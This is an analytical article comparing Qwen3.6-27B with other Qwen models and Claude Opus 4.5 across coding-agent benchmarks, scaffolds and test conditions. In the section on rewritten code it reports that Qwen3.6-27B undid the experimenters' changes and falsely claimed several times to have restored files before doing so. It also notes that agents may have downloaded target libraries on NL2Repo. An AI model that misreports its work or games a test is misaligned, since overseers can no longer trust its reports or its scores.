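Terminal-Bench 2.1 is a repaired version of Terminal-Bench 2.0, the benchmark in Alibaba's table. Artificial Analysis runs its 89 tasks three times each in Terminus-2, allowing 250 steps and at least two hours, with no cap on total tokens. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 44.9 percent, 6.6 points below the figure Alibaba reported for it on version 2.0. The repairs tended to raise scores, so the drop is more likely due to Alibaba's generous time and hardware than to a harder test.

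If the 27B model lost as much, its score would fall from 59.3 to about 53. The effect on the 397B model is harder to guess because its 52.5 may be an old score from tighter conditions. If so, its score would fall less, and most of the 27B model's lead could disappear.

Vals AI, another testing company, keeps a Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard with 76 entries, but neither of the two models is on it. Three other models on the leaderboard scored below the 59.3 percent that Alibaba reports for Qwen3.6-27B. Alibaba's closed Qwen3.6-Plus scored 53.2 percent in Terminus-2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 57.3, and Qwen3.8-27B, the successor to Qwen3.6-27B, scored 58.4. The older 27B model is unlikely to be better than its successor, so the 59.3 is probably due in part to Alibaba's test conditions.

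The same leaderboard shows how much changing the scaffold could alter such comparisons. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 76.4 percent in Terminus-2 and 57.3 percent in Codex. Buchanan and colleagues found that an OpenAI model scored higher in Codex than in Terminus-2, so neither scaffold is harder in every case.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 is too difficult to help with this comparison. Artificial Analysis runs each of its 66 tasks three times, so every model gets 198 attempts. According to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.6 27B (Reasoning) vs. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*, Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.0 percent. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 4.0 percent, or eight successes, although it had reached 70.8 percent on Vals AI's version 2.1 leaderboard. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also scored zero. The test therefore can't show which of the two Qwen models is better at coding, and it would probably be no more informative about the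 397B model.

The tie between Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on Terminal-Bench Hard doesn't mean that they are equally good agents, because the 27B model leads on two newer tests of office work. It scores 816 to 717 on AA-Briefcase, a rating based on business projects with many source files, and 11.0 percent to 5.2 percent on AutomationBench-AA, which tests workflows across several business applications. A model's rank on one agent test is evidently a poor predictor of its rank on another, since the 27B model beats Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview by 816 to 457 on AA-Briefcase but trails it by 11.0 percent to 35.4 percent on AutomationBench-AA.

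### Agreement, disagreement and the missing test

Alibaba's and Artificial Analysis's results agree most closely outside coding. There, Alibaba's table mostly favours the 397B model, and Artificial Analysis scores it higher on GPQA Diamond, at 89.3 to 84.2. The outside index scores support the more modest reading of Alibaba's coding claim, that the 27B model roughly matches a model with fifteen times as many parameters. They don't support the word "surpassing", because the 397B model leads on both coding tests in both modes.

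The Intelligence Index doesn't include SWE-bench, and a matched run of both models on repairs to real software is still missing. Such a test would run both models unquantized in the same public scaffold, with the same token and time limits and several attempts per task, and would publish the results for each task. The tasks should also be newer than April 2026. SWE-rebench, a benchmark built from fresh GitHub issues, is designed to supply them.

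Such a run would need many more tasks to confirm a small lead than a large one. If the two models' results have a correlation of 0.5, a one-point lead like the one on SWE-bench Verified would need about 7,000 tasks to reach 1.96 standard errors, far more than any benchmark in Alibaba's coding table contains. A lead of 6.8 points, as on Terminal-Bench 2.0, would need only about 200. Outsiders could therefore find out whether the 27B model has a substantial lead at terminal work, but a one-point difference in repairing software is probably too small for anyone to confirm.

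## Judging the comparison with Claude Opus 4.5

In its release post, Alibaba claims that Qwen3.6-27B leads Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, but not that it leads Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. The score table also includes Opus 4.5, so readers may assume that it and Qwen3.6-27B are equals. The Decoder wrote that Qwen3.6-27B "holds its own" against Opus 4.5, but only on reasoning and multimodal tasks. In coding, Opus 4.5 is probably still better at repairing software, while most of the other tests are too small to rank the two models.

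The table uses the scores from the Hugging Face copy of the model card. A negative lead means Opus 4.5 is ahead. The standard errors are calculated assuming that the two models' results are independent.

| Benchmark | Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.6-27B | Lead of the 27B model | Gap in standard errors | Who measured Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.9 | 77.2 | −3.7 | 1.4 | Anthropic |
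| SWE-bench Pro | 57.1 | 53.5 | −3.6 | 1.4 | Alibaba |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 77.5 | 71.3 | −6.2 | 1.7 | Unclear |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 59.3 | 59.3 | 0 | 0 | Anthropic |
| SkillsBench | 45.3 | 48.2 | 2.9 | 0.4 | Unclear |
| QwenWebBench (a rating) | 1536 | 1487 | −49 | Unknown | Alibaba |
| NL2Repo | 43.2 | 36.2 | −7.0 | At least 1.0 | Unclear |
| Claw-Eval, average | 76.6 | 72.4 | −4.2 | At least 0.7 | Unclear |
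| Claw-Eval, Pass^3 | 59.6 | 60.6 | 1.0 | 0.1 | Unclear |
| QwenClawBench | 52.3 | 53.4 | 1.1 | At least 0.2 | Alibaba |

The 27B model trails in six rows, ties in one and leads in three. All three leads could easily be due to chance. Its lead on Claw-Eval's Pass^3 is a single task, 63 out of 104 against 62.

Opus 4.5's leads are larger, but no single lead with a known margin of error reaches 1.96 standard errors. Across the three SWE-bench tests combined, Opus 4.5 is ahead by about 63 tasks out of 1,531, or 2.5 standard errors. A gap that large would occur about 1 percent of the time if the models were equally good. This calculation assumes that both models were tested under the same conditions, but on SWE-bench Verified they were not.

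The 49-point gap on QwenWebBench means the judge model should prefer Opus 4.5's page about 57 percent of the time. Alibaba runs this test privately, so a win for Opus 4.5 is some evidence that the judge doesn't simply prefer the style of Qwen models.

### Where the Claude scores come from

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 gives 80.9 percent on SWE-bench Verified and 59.27 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which both match Alibaba's table after rounding. Alibaba Cloud had already published the same two scores in its February table for Qwen3.5, so they can't come from a new test in April. The Verified score also seems to come from Anthropic, which averaged five runs, because a single run can only score a multiple of 0.2 percent and 80.9 isn't one.

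On SWE-bench Pro, Anthropic reported 52.0 percent for Opus 4.5, but Alibaba's table lists 57.1. Alibaba says it ran all the baselines on its corrected tasks, so it must have tested Opus 4.5 itself. This is the fairest of the three SWE-bench comparisons, and Opus 4.5 leads the 27B model by 3.6 points. Two equally good models would differ by that much about one time in six. Comparing the 27B model's 53.5 with Anthropic's 52.0 would wrongly put the 27B model ahead.

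It is harder to tell where the other scores came from. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Anthropic reported 76.2 percent, while Alibaba gives 77.5, as it did in February. Using Anthropic's score would shrink the 27B model's deficit from 6.2 points to 4.9. On SkillsBench, Claude's 45.3 percent can't come from five complete runs, because 176 successes in 390 attempts round to 45.1 percent and 177 round to 45.4. The other five models' scores in that row are all possible. Alibaba may have lost a few of Claude's attempts to crashes, or taken the score from another source that used different tasks. If the tasks were different, the 27B model's lead on SkillsBench would mean very little.

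### What the Terminal-Bench tie is worth

Anthropic and Alibaba both ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 in the scaffold Terminus-2, but their other settings differed. Anthropic let Opus 4.5 use up to 128,000 tokens for reasoning and ran each of the 89 tasks 15 times. Opus 4.5 scored 57.8 percent with a limit of 64,000 tokens and 25 runs per task. If Alibaba had copied that figure, the table would show the 27B model ahead by 1.5 points instead of a tie.

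The two companies' computer setups also differed. Anthropic found that tight resource limits, mostly on memory, made its results unreliable by up to 13 percent, and it doubled the limits when a task had problems. Alibaba's limits were probably looser for most tasks. In a later Anthropic experiment, very loose limits added almost 4 points to a Claude model's score. If Opus 4.5 gained as much, it would score about 63 under Alibaba's conditions, though Alibaba's limit of 80,000 tokens per reply might reduce that gain.

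Hosting also affects other companies' models. Anthropic reports in a footnote to *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* that an improved hosting environment raised Gemini 3's score from Google's figure of 54.2 percent to 56.7, and the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 from 47.6 to 48.6. Both runs used Terminus-2. An exact tie between scores from two different companies is therefore partly a coincidence.

Anthropic's margin of 1.34 points on the score of 59.27 covers only the variation between attempts. The choice of 89 tasks adds far more uncertainty. The standard error of the difference between the two models is about 7.4 points, so the true gap could be as much as 14 points in either direction, or about 10 if the models' results on individual tasks have a correlation of 0.5.

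A test by a single outside company favours Opus 4.5. Artificial Analysis measured 44 percent for it on Terminal-Bench Hard, according to *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*, against 34.8 percent for the 27B model with reasoning. That is a difference of about 12 successes in 132 attempts. With only 44 tasks in the test, the 9-point lead is just 0.9 standard errors. (The same article gives Opus 4.5 a score of 70 on the company's Intelligence Index, but on an older version, so it can't be compared with the 27B model's 45.8.)

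### SWE-bench Verified in a shared scaffold

The two SWE-bench Verified scores in Alibaba's table come from different scaffolds, and Opus 4.5's score depends on the scaffold. SWE-bench's maintainers compare language models by running them all in mini-swe-agent, which gives a model only a command shell. Willison's *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (2026) reports that Opus 4.5 came first in their February 2026 run with 76.8 percent. That is 4.1 points below Anthropic's own figure. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)*, a collection of published results, lists Opus 4.5 at 77.8 in mini-swe-agent, 78.2 in SWE-agent and 79.0 in OpenHands.

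Alibaba's score of 77.2 for the 27B model doesn't show that it beats Opus 4.5, which scored 76.8, because the two models were tested with different scaffolds. Alibaba chose the scaffold for its own model, while the SWE-bench maintainers gave every model the same simple one. The independent researcher who reported 90.0 percent for the 27B model with Claude Code also reported 67.8 for it in mini-swe-agent. If the conditions matched those of the February run, Opus 4.5 would lead by 9.0 points, or 3.2 standard errors, which would be the clearest difference between the two models on any test. However, the researcher didn't specify how the 67.8 was counted, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

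Opus 4.5's score in Alibaba's internal scaffold is unknown. If it were between 76.8 and 79.0, as in the public scaffolds, Opus 4.5 would lose most of its 3.7-point lead over the 27B model on Verified. In a scaffold that suits it, the 27B model would then be about as good as Opus 4.5, but it would still be well behind in a plain one.

Opus 4.5 also scored 80.9 percent without extended thinking, its mode for reasoning at length, and 80.6 percent with it. The 27B model reasons by default, and Artificial Analysis found it much weaker at terminal work without reasoning. At medium effort, Opus 4.5 matched the best score of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier and smaller Anthropic model, while using 76 percent fewer output tokens. Anthropic reported that score as 77.2 percent, the same as Alibaba's figure for the 27B model.

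Part of Opus 4.5's lead could come from memory, since OpenAI got it, among other models, to reproduce original repairs. Anthropic tried to keep test material out of the training data, for example by dropping documents that shared more than 40 percent of their 20-token sequences with a benchmark. It still found rephrased questions from a mathematics exam in the data afterwards.

### Both models on rewritten code

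The most closely matched test of Opus 4.5 and Qwen3.6-27B is in *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), which examines whether agents still repair a fault when the code around it looks different but behaves the same. The study tested these two models, as well as Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5, on 28 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from SWE-bench Pro. Each model worked in two scaffolds, mini-swe-agent and OpenCode. OpenCode offers 13 tools and can hand parts of a job to subordinate agents.

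For every task, each agent made 20 attempts on the original code and one attempt on each of 20 rewritten versions of the project. A program produced each version using three rewriting rules drawn at random from a set of 14. One rule swaps the two branches of an if statement and reverses its condition. Others rename local variables, split a text string in two or add a method that does nothing. The experiment took 17,280 runs.

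Using a new version for every run makes the average more precise. If the agent makes R runs in total and K on each version, the variance of its average success rate is:

variance = (Kσ² + ν) / R

Here σ² is how much the versions differ in difficulty and ν is the random variation when an agent repeats the same version. For a fixed R, the variance is smallest when K is 1.

Mahmud and colleagues selected only tasks that Opus 4.5 had already solved. For Verified they used the official leaderboard's results, and for Pro they ran Opus 4.5 and kept 26 tasks that it passed. On the original code, the four models together solved 89.1 percent of the Verified runs in mini-swe-agent and 81.2 percent in OpenCode. On Pro they solved 76.4 and 79.3 percent. Because of the selection, these rates are a poor guide to performance on the full benchmarks, and any ranking by resolve rate favors Opus 4.5. The experiment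 is more useful for measuring how much each model's performance drops when the code changes.

The table shows how many percentage points the resolve rate dropped after the rewriting. Mahmud and colleagues state four of the drops directly. The approximate ranges follow from their four-model averages and what they report about the other models.

| Benchmark and scaffold | Qwen3.6-27B | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
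| Verified, mini-swe-agent | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Verified, OpenCode | 5.5 | 0.5 to 2.5 |
| Pro, mini-swe-agent | Less than 3 | 6.7 |
| Pro, OpenCode | 3.1 to 4.2 | 2.0 to 3.5 |

On both benchmarks, the 27B model lost less than Opus 4.5 in mini-swe-agent but more in OpenCode. Mahmud and colleagues call this kind of result a "jagged robustness frontier", because no ranking of the four models holds across scaffolds. Someone who picks the 27B model for its steadiness in mini-swe-agent could find it less steady than Opus 4.5 after moving to OpenCode.

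Three tasks account for about two-thirds of Opus 4.5's 6.7-point drop, and without them its average loss would be about 2.5 points. The 27B model's success rate fell by 35 points on a task from the plotting library Matplotlib and rose by 35 points on one from Seaborn. These changes cancelled out, so its average drop of 0.2 points doesn't show that rewriting left it unaffected. With 28 tasks, a 35-point change on one task moves the average by 1.25 points.

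Six of the 16 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark showed a drop too large to be explained by variation between runs. Chance alone would produce about one. So rewriting makes agents somewhat less reliable. But the study's confidence intervals treat the 54 tasks as fixed, so they don't show how the models would compare on other tasks. No combination of model and scaffold had a clear drop on both benchmarks.

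The runs show some ways harmless changes can mislead an agent. Opus 4.5 searched a library catalogue project for a keyword from the issue and found several unused strings that the rewriting program had inserted. On a Matplotlib task in OpenCode, Qwen3.6-27B noticed the strange code and decided to restore the original files, but claimed several times to have restored them before doing so. An agent that restores the files is no longer tested on the rewritten code, so the researchers limited the rewriting to make it harder to notice.

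Rewriting also raised the average cost of the Verified tasks that the agents solved, by between 4.0 and 22.9 percent in all eight combinations of model and scaffold. The increase was smallest for Opus 4.5 in mini-swe-agent, which took about 20 percent fewer steps but wrote more than twice as many tokens per step.

The small losses on Verified don't rule out memorized repairs as an explanation for the models' scores, because the rewriting left the text of each issue unchanged, and a model could still recognize the task from that text.

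### An older Claude model

Opus 4.5 was five months old when Alibaba released Qwen3.6-27B, and Anthropic already had newer models. Steel.dev's *SWE-bench Verified* lists Claude Opus 4.7, released the same month as the 27B model, at 87.6 percent. Newer versions don't always score higher, since Opus 4.6 scored 75.6 percent in the February mini-swe-agent run, 1.2 points below Opus 4.5. But according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.0 percent in mini-swe-agent by September 1, about 20 points above Opus 4.5's result in the same scaffold.

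Scores that high partly reflect the faulty tasks that OpenAI found in the benchmark. The gap is also large on the broader Artificial Analysis index, where Opus 5 scored 63 and Qwen3.6-27B scored 38 on the version in use in August. Even if the 27B model truly tied with Opus 4.5, it would match Anthropic's best model from late 2025 but be well behind the Claude models available now.

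## Separating newer training from architecture

Alibaba compares Qwen3.6-27B, a newer dense model, with Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, an older mixture-of-experts model. Results from its other models help separate the effect of generation from that of architecture, and they suggest that the newer generation accounts for nearly all of the 27B model's lead. The older Qwen3.5-27B, which has the same size and design as Qwen3.6-27B, roughly matched the 397B model on the SWE-bench tests but was well behind it on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

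### Five models from two generations

The table combines the scores from Alibaba Cloud's model cards for Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the latter as reproduced in jacob361's *den* on Hugging Face. Both cards list the same test conditions. The two 27B models are dense, and the other three are mixture-of-experts models.

| Benchmark | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B |
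|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 70.0 | 73.4 | 75.0 | 77.2 | 76.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 44.6 | 49.5 | 51.2 | 53.5 | 50.9 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 60.3 | 67.2 | 69.3 | 71.3 | 69.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 40.5 | 51.5 | 41.6 | 59.3 | 52.5 |
| SkillsBench | 4.4 | 28.7 | 27.2 | 48.2 | 30.0 |
| QwenWebBench (a rating) | 978 | 1397 | 1068 | 1487 | 1186 |
| NL2Repo | 20.5 | 29.4 | 27.3 | 36.2 | 32.2 |
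| Claw-Eval, average | 65.4 | 68.7 | 64.3 | 72.4 | 70.7 |
| Claw-Eval, Pass^3 | 51.0 | 50.0 | 46.2 | 60.6 | 48.1 |
| QwenClawBench | 47.7 | 52.6 | 52.2 | 53.4 | 51.8 |

Within the Qwen3.5 generation, the dense 27B model and the 397B model are almost level at repairing software. They differ by 1.2 points on SWE-bench Verified and 0.3 on SWE-bench Pro, and tie on SWE-bench Multilingual. Part of this closeness comes from Alibaba's unexplained rescoring of Qwen3.5-27B. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the 27B model trails by 10.9 points, or about ten of the 89 tasks.

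The 27B model's lead over the 397B model is therefore the sum of two differences:

lead = (Qwen3.6-27B − Qwen3.5-27B) + (Qwen3.5-27B − Qwen3.5-397B-A17B)

The first difference is the gain from the newer generation, with size and design unchanged. The second compares a small dense model with a large mixture-of-experts model of the same generation. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the 6.8-point lead is a 17.7-point gain minus a 10.9-point deficit. The next table shows the same breakdown for every row, and its last column shows how much the 35B-A3B model gained between the same two generations.

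| Benchmark | Lead over the 397B model | Gain of the 27B from the newer generation | Lead of the older 27B over the 397B | Gain of the 35B-A3B from the newer generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 1.0 | 2.2 | −1.2 | 3.4 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 2.6 | 2.3 | 0.3 | 4.9 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 6.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 6.8 | 17.7 | −10.9 | 11.0 |
| SkillsBench | 18.2 | 21.0 | −2.8 | 24.3 |
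| QwenWebBench (a rating) | 301 | 419 | −118 | 419 |
| NL2Repo | 4.0 | 8.9 | −4.9 | 8.9 |
| Claw-Eval, average | 1.7 | 8.1 | −6.4 | 3.3 |
| Claw-Eval, Pass^3 | 12.5 | 14.4 | −1.9 | −1.0 |
| QwenClawBench | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 4.9 |

In seven of the ten rows, the 27B model's gain from the older generation to the newer one was larger than its final lead over the 397B model, because the older 27B model was behind. The gain equaled the lead on Multilingual and made up most of it on Pro and QwenClawBench. The dense design can help explain why a 27B model came close to the 397B model, but the design was the same in February and April, so it can't explain why the 27B model moved ahead between those months.

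The mixture-of-experts model improved too, in nine of the ten rows. The two designs gained the same amount on NL2Repo and on QwenWebBench. The 419-point rating gain on QwenWebBench means the judge model should prefer the newer model's web page about 92 percent of the time. So most of what Alibaba changed in Qwen3.6 worked for both designs.

### How solid the gains are

The 27B model's 2.2-point gain on SWE-bench Verified is 11 tasks, or 0.8 standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance. Its gains on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SkillsBench are 2.4 and 2.8 standard errors. The 35B-A3B model's clearest signs of progress are on SkillsBench (4.3 standard errors) and on the three SWE-bench tests together, where it gained about 74 tasks out of 1,531, or 2.8 standard errors. The 27B model gained only about 34 tasks on those three tests.

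The jump on SkillsBench is hard to interpret. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B solved only 4.4 percent of its tasks, although it did nearly as well as Qwen3.5-27B on Terminal-Bench. This adds to the suspicion that some of the models worked poorly with OpenCode. If they did, part of the gain comes from fixing a compatibility problem.

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the 397B model's 52.5 is probably an old score from February, and the two small Qwen3.5 models' scores seem to be old too. Qwen's original card for Qwen3.5-27B gave 41.6 for that model and 40.5 for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Both scores are the same in the April tables, although the SWE-bench Verified scores of all three models changed. The 40.5 can't come from five complete runs, which would make 445 attempts, because 180 successes round to 40.4 percent and 181 round to 40.7.

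If the February tests had stricter resource limits, looser limits explain part of the gains. Anthropic measured a 6-point effect from such limits on a Claude model. Subtracting 6 points would still leave gains from training of almost 12 points for the 27B model and 5 points for the 35B-A3B model.

### What the dense design contributes

Qwen3.6-27B beats Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in all ten rows, by about 4 points on each SWE-bench test and by 7.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The two models share a training generation and have similar total parameter counts. In the Qwen3.5 generation, the dense model led in eight of the ten rows. For a user whose hardware only has enough memory for models of about 30 billion parameters, the dense model was better at coding in both generations.

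Qwen3.6-27B has this advantage while using nine times as many parameters per token as Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so the comparison can't show whether a dense model is better for the same amount of computation.

Qwen3.5-122B-A10B has 4.5 times as many parameters as the dense Qwen3.5-27B but uses only 10 billion per token. In their original card, the two models score almost the same on SWE-bench Verified, at 72.0 for the 122B model and 72.4 for the 27B, but the larger model leads on Terminal-Bench 2.0 by 49.4 to 41.6. Of the four Qwen3.5 models compared, the two with more than 100 billion total parameters scored around 50 on Terminal-Bench, and the two small ones scored around 41, whether dense or not. Total size may therefore matter more for terminal work than for repairing Python projects. Four models and 89 tasks provide only weak evidence for this, and controlled experiments would be a better test.

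### What Alibaba disclosed about Qwen3.6

Alibaba says it built Qwen3.6 on user feedback and put stability and practical usefulness first. The model card lists two main improvements. One is "agentic coding", especially front-end work and reasoning about whole repositories, which fits the large gains on QwenWebBench and NL2Repo. The other is the ability to reuse earlier reasoning, which users turn on with the preserve_thinking setting.

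Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a login fault. The model reasons about two possible causes, rules one out and edits a file. The developer then asks the agent to test the repair. By default, the software keeps only the reasoning written since the latest user message, so it drops the reasoning about the two causes from the context. The edit is still there, but the model may have to work out again why it ruled out the other cause. With preserve_thinking on, the earlier reasoning stays. Alibaba gave Qwen3.6 extra training to use this reasoning, since a model trained without old reasoning in its context might ignore it or make mistakes because of it.

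According to Alibaba, the setting makes an agent's decisions more consistent and often reduces total token use, because the model repeats less of its reasoning. It also lets the software reuse more of the KV cache, since deleting reasoning from the middle of a conversation means recomputing the cache for everything after the deletion. But the old reasoning takes up space in the context window.

It is unclear how much preserve_thinking contributed to the benchmark scores. A SWE-bench task starts with one message containing the issue, and the rest of the conversation is the model's commands and their output. If the scaffold labels the output as tool results, the model keeps all its reasoning by default, and preserve_thinking makes no difference. If the scaffold sends each output as a new user message, the default setting deletes the reasoning at every step, and preserve_thinking could help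 a lot. Alibaba's footnotes list the temperature and context length but not this setting. Alibaba evidently considers it useful, because Qwen's card for the later Qwen3.8-27B lists it as on by default.

The Qwen3.6-27B card omits most of what would explain the gains, including the training data, the amount of computation and the reinforcement-learning tasks. It lists "Pre-training & Post-training" as the training stage but doesn't specify whether Alibaba pre-trained the model from scratch or continued from Qwen3.5-27B. It also doesn't specify whether Alibaba trained the model to imitate examples from a larger one. If it did, the 27B model's success would depend partly on a large model that users never run.

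Qwen3.6-27B scored only 0.4 points higher than its predecessor on SuperGPQA, a knowledge test. A broad improvement in pre-training would probably have raised that score more, so the main change was more likely in post-training.

### How far post-training alone can go

Ornith-1.0-35B, a model from another developer, DeepReinforce, provides a test of that explanation. DeepReinforce trained the older mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B further with reinforcement learning on coding tasks, without changing its architecture. The method improves the scaffold together with the model's attempts at the tasks. The table shows the scores from a Hugging Face page for a quantized version of Ornith, along with Alibaba's scores for Qwen3.6-27B.

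| Benchmark | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Ornith-1.0-35B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 70.0 | 73.4 | 75.6 | 77.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 44.6 | 49.5 | 50.4 | 53.5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 60.3 | 67.2 | 69.3 | 71.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, Terminus-2 | 41.4 | 52.5 | 64.2 | 63.4 |

Ornith gained 22.8 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, about twice the difference between Alibaba's two generations. The gain was slightly larger in Claude Code, from 38.9 to 62.8, so it doesn't depend on a single scaffold. Ornith has 3 billion active parameters and a Qwen3.5 base, yet it is about level with the dense Qwen3.6-27B on terminal work and about two points behind on Verified and Multilingual. Post-training can therefore close most of the gap between the two designs, at least on these benchmarks.

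The scores in the last column may come from different test conditions, so small differences between Ornith and Qwen3.6-27B mean little. Artificial Analysis measured 44.9 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on Terminal-Bench 2.1, 7.6 points below the figure in the table. Training aimed at coding agents may also raise benchmark scores more than it improves everyday work.

Phai-A1, a further-trained version of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, reportedly scores 83.6 percent on SWE-bench Verified. That would put it 10.2 points above the model it started from and 6.4 above Qwen3.6-27B. But its test setup is undisclosed, and changing only the scaffold moved Qwen3.6-27B's score by about 20 points. The reported score also equals the highest that OpenAI's audit implies a model can reach without passing faulty tasks, so Phai-A1 would have had to solve every sound task or pass some of the faulty ones. Ornith is better evidence for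 the effect of post-training.

### Qwen3.8-27B: the same layout, trained again

Scores rose again in August, when Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B with the same basic architecture as Qwen3.6-27B. The new model's card lists the same number of layers, the same widths and the same mix of attention types, and describes the generation as "built on the architectural foundation of Qwen3.5".

| Benchmark | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.7-Plus (closed) | Qwen3.8-27B |
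|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 63.4 | 64.0 | 73.0 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 53.5 | 57.6 | 61.7 |
| NL2Repo | 36.2 | 41.1 | 42.3 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 13.3 | 14.2 | 42.2 |
| QwenSWEBench (Alibaba's own) | 49.3 | 59.2 | 79.0 |

The most striking gain is on DeepSWE, another test of coding agents, where the score more than tripled. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, noted that the new model also passed Qwen3.7-Plus, a hosted model that was among Qwen's strongest of any size in May.

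Changes in the test setup may affect some of these comparisons. Alibaba says it ran the Qwen models on SWE-bench Pro in Claude Code, with a context window of 256,000 tokens. In April it used its internal scaffold and 200,000 tokens, yet Qwen3.6-27B has the same score, 53.5, in both model cards. That could be a coincidence, or Alibaba may have copied the April figure, in which case the 8.2-point gain includes the effect of a new scaffold.

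Qwen3.6-27B's NL2Repo score is also unchanged, at 36.2. According to the August card, Alibaba blocked commands that an agent could use to download the library it was supposed to write. The April card lists no such block. If there was none in April, some of that month's NL2Repo scores, and the 27B model's four-point lead over the 397B model, could reflect downloading rather than programming.

Longer reasoning may also explain part of the progress. Willison asked Qwen3.8-27B to write code that draws a pelican on a bicycle. At the default reasoning effort, the model wrote 22,276 tokens of reasoning before 3,223 tokens of output, which took 21 minutes. With reasoning off, it took just over two minutes and produced a worse picture. Any gain from longer reasoning requires extra computation on every task.

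### The missing Qwen3.6-397B

The best way to isolate the effect of design and size in April would be to compare Qwen3.6-27B with a 397B model that had Qwen3.6 training, but Qwen's repository lists no such open model. Other models' gains from Qwen3.5 to Qwen3.6 allow a rough guess at its scores. If the 397B model had gained as much as the 35B-A3B did, it would have reached 79.6 on SWE-bench Verified and 63.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, and beaten Qwen3.6-27B in nine of the ten rows, all except Claw-Eval's Pass^3. If it had gained only as much as the 27B model, it would have led in seven rows, tied in one and trailed by less than half a point in two. Both guesses may be too generous, because stronger models have fewer failures left to correct and often gain less from further training. But the 397B model needed only 1.0 more point on SWE-bench Verified and 6.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 to match Qwen3.6-27B,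 and the 35B-A3B gained more than that on both.

The closest substitute is Qwen3.6-Plus, a closed model. Alibaba left it out of its April table for the 27B model, and outsiders can't inspect its weights to confirm its size or design. Vals AI's Terminal-Bench 2.1 results allow a rough comparison. Qwen3.6-Plus scored 53.2 percent and Qwen3.8-27B scored 58.4, which is 14.6 points below Alibaba's own figure of 73.0 for Qwen3.8-27B. If Qwen3.6-27B's 63.4 fell by the same amount, it would score about 49, four points behind Qwen3.6-Plus. With 89 tasks, that gap is too small to show which model, if either, is better.

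The Qwen3.8 generation has both a large mixture-of-experts model and a dense 27B model that are open. Qwen's card for the larger model, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, which has 2.4 trillion total parameters, reports 86.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, against 73.0 for the dense Qwen3.8-27B. The lead of 13.6 points is 2.3 standard errors. The larger model uses 95 billion parameters per token, 3.5 times as many as the dense one, so it has an advantage in computation that the 397B model lacked. Still, in both generations with open models of both sizes, the large mixture-of-experts model led the dense 27B on terminal work by more than 10 points. Qwen3.6 would probably have followed the same pattern if it had included a large open model.

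### When the mixture-of-experts model wins

Six days before it released Qwen3.6-27B, Alibaba Cloud announced that a small mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, outperformed the dense Qwen3.5-27B on several important coding benchmarks. In the table of five models above, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B leads in seven of the ten rows and trails on the three SWE-bench tests.

A larger reversal came on December 4. Qwen4-35B-A3B, which uses about 3 billion parameters per token, beat the dense Qwen3.8-27B on 10 of the 12 tests in Alibaba's table, according to 智东西's *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026), a Chinese news report on the release. It scored 61.8 on DeepSWE 1.1 and 51.7 on NL2Repo. Qwen3.8-27B scored 42.2 and 42.3 on those tests in the August card, though the test conditions may have changed since. Artificial Analysis also ranked the new model higher on its broader Intelligence Index, 25 to 20.

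The newer model won both comparisons. In April it was dense and the older model was a mixture of experts, and in December the designs were reversed. Neither result is good evidence that one design is better for coding. The December result is even harder to interpret, because Alibaba changed the architecture along with the training.

The new model combines linear attention with sparse attention, which reads only part of the earlier text. Qwen3.6 used full attention instead of sparse attention. The new model also has a large lookup table of embeddings for n-grams, which are short runs of tokens. *Qwen4's 35B is really about 55B* (Kellogg, 2026) explains the lookup step by step. When the model reaches the last token of "for i in", it takes the last two tokens ("i in") and the last three ("for i in"). It converts each group into eight addresses in the table and reads a row of 128 numbers at each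 address. The sixteen rows form a vector of 2,048 numbers. Learned gates in the second layer control how much of this vector the model adds before attention.

The table holds 20.5 billion parameters that are not included in the "35B" in the model's name. Another 2 billion are used to predict several tokens ahead, bringing the total to about 57 billion, the figure on Qwen's Hugging Face page. The model therefore stores about twice as many parameters as the dense Qwen3.8-27B. It reads only sixteen of the table's rows per token, so the table can stay in ordinary memory. Unsloth's *Qwen4 35B-A3B*, a guide to running the model at home, describes keeping the table on a solid-state drive.

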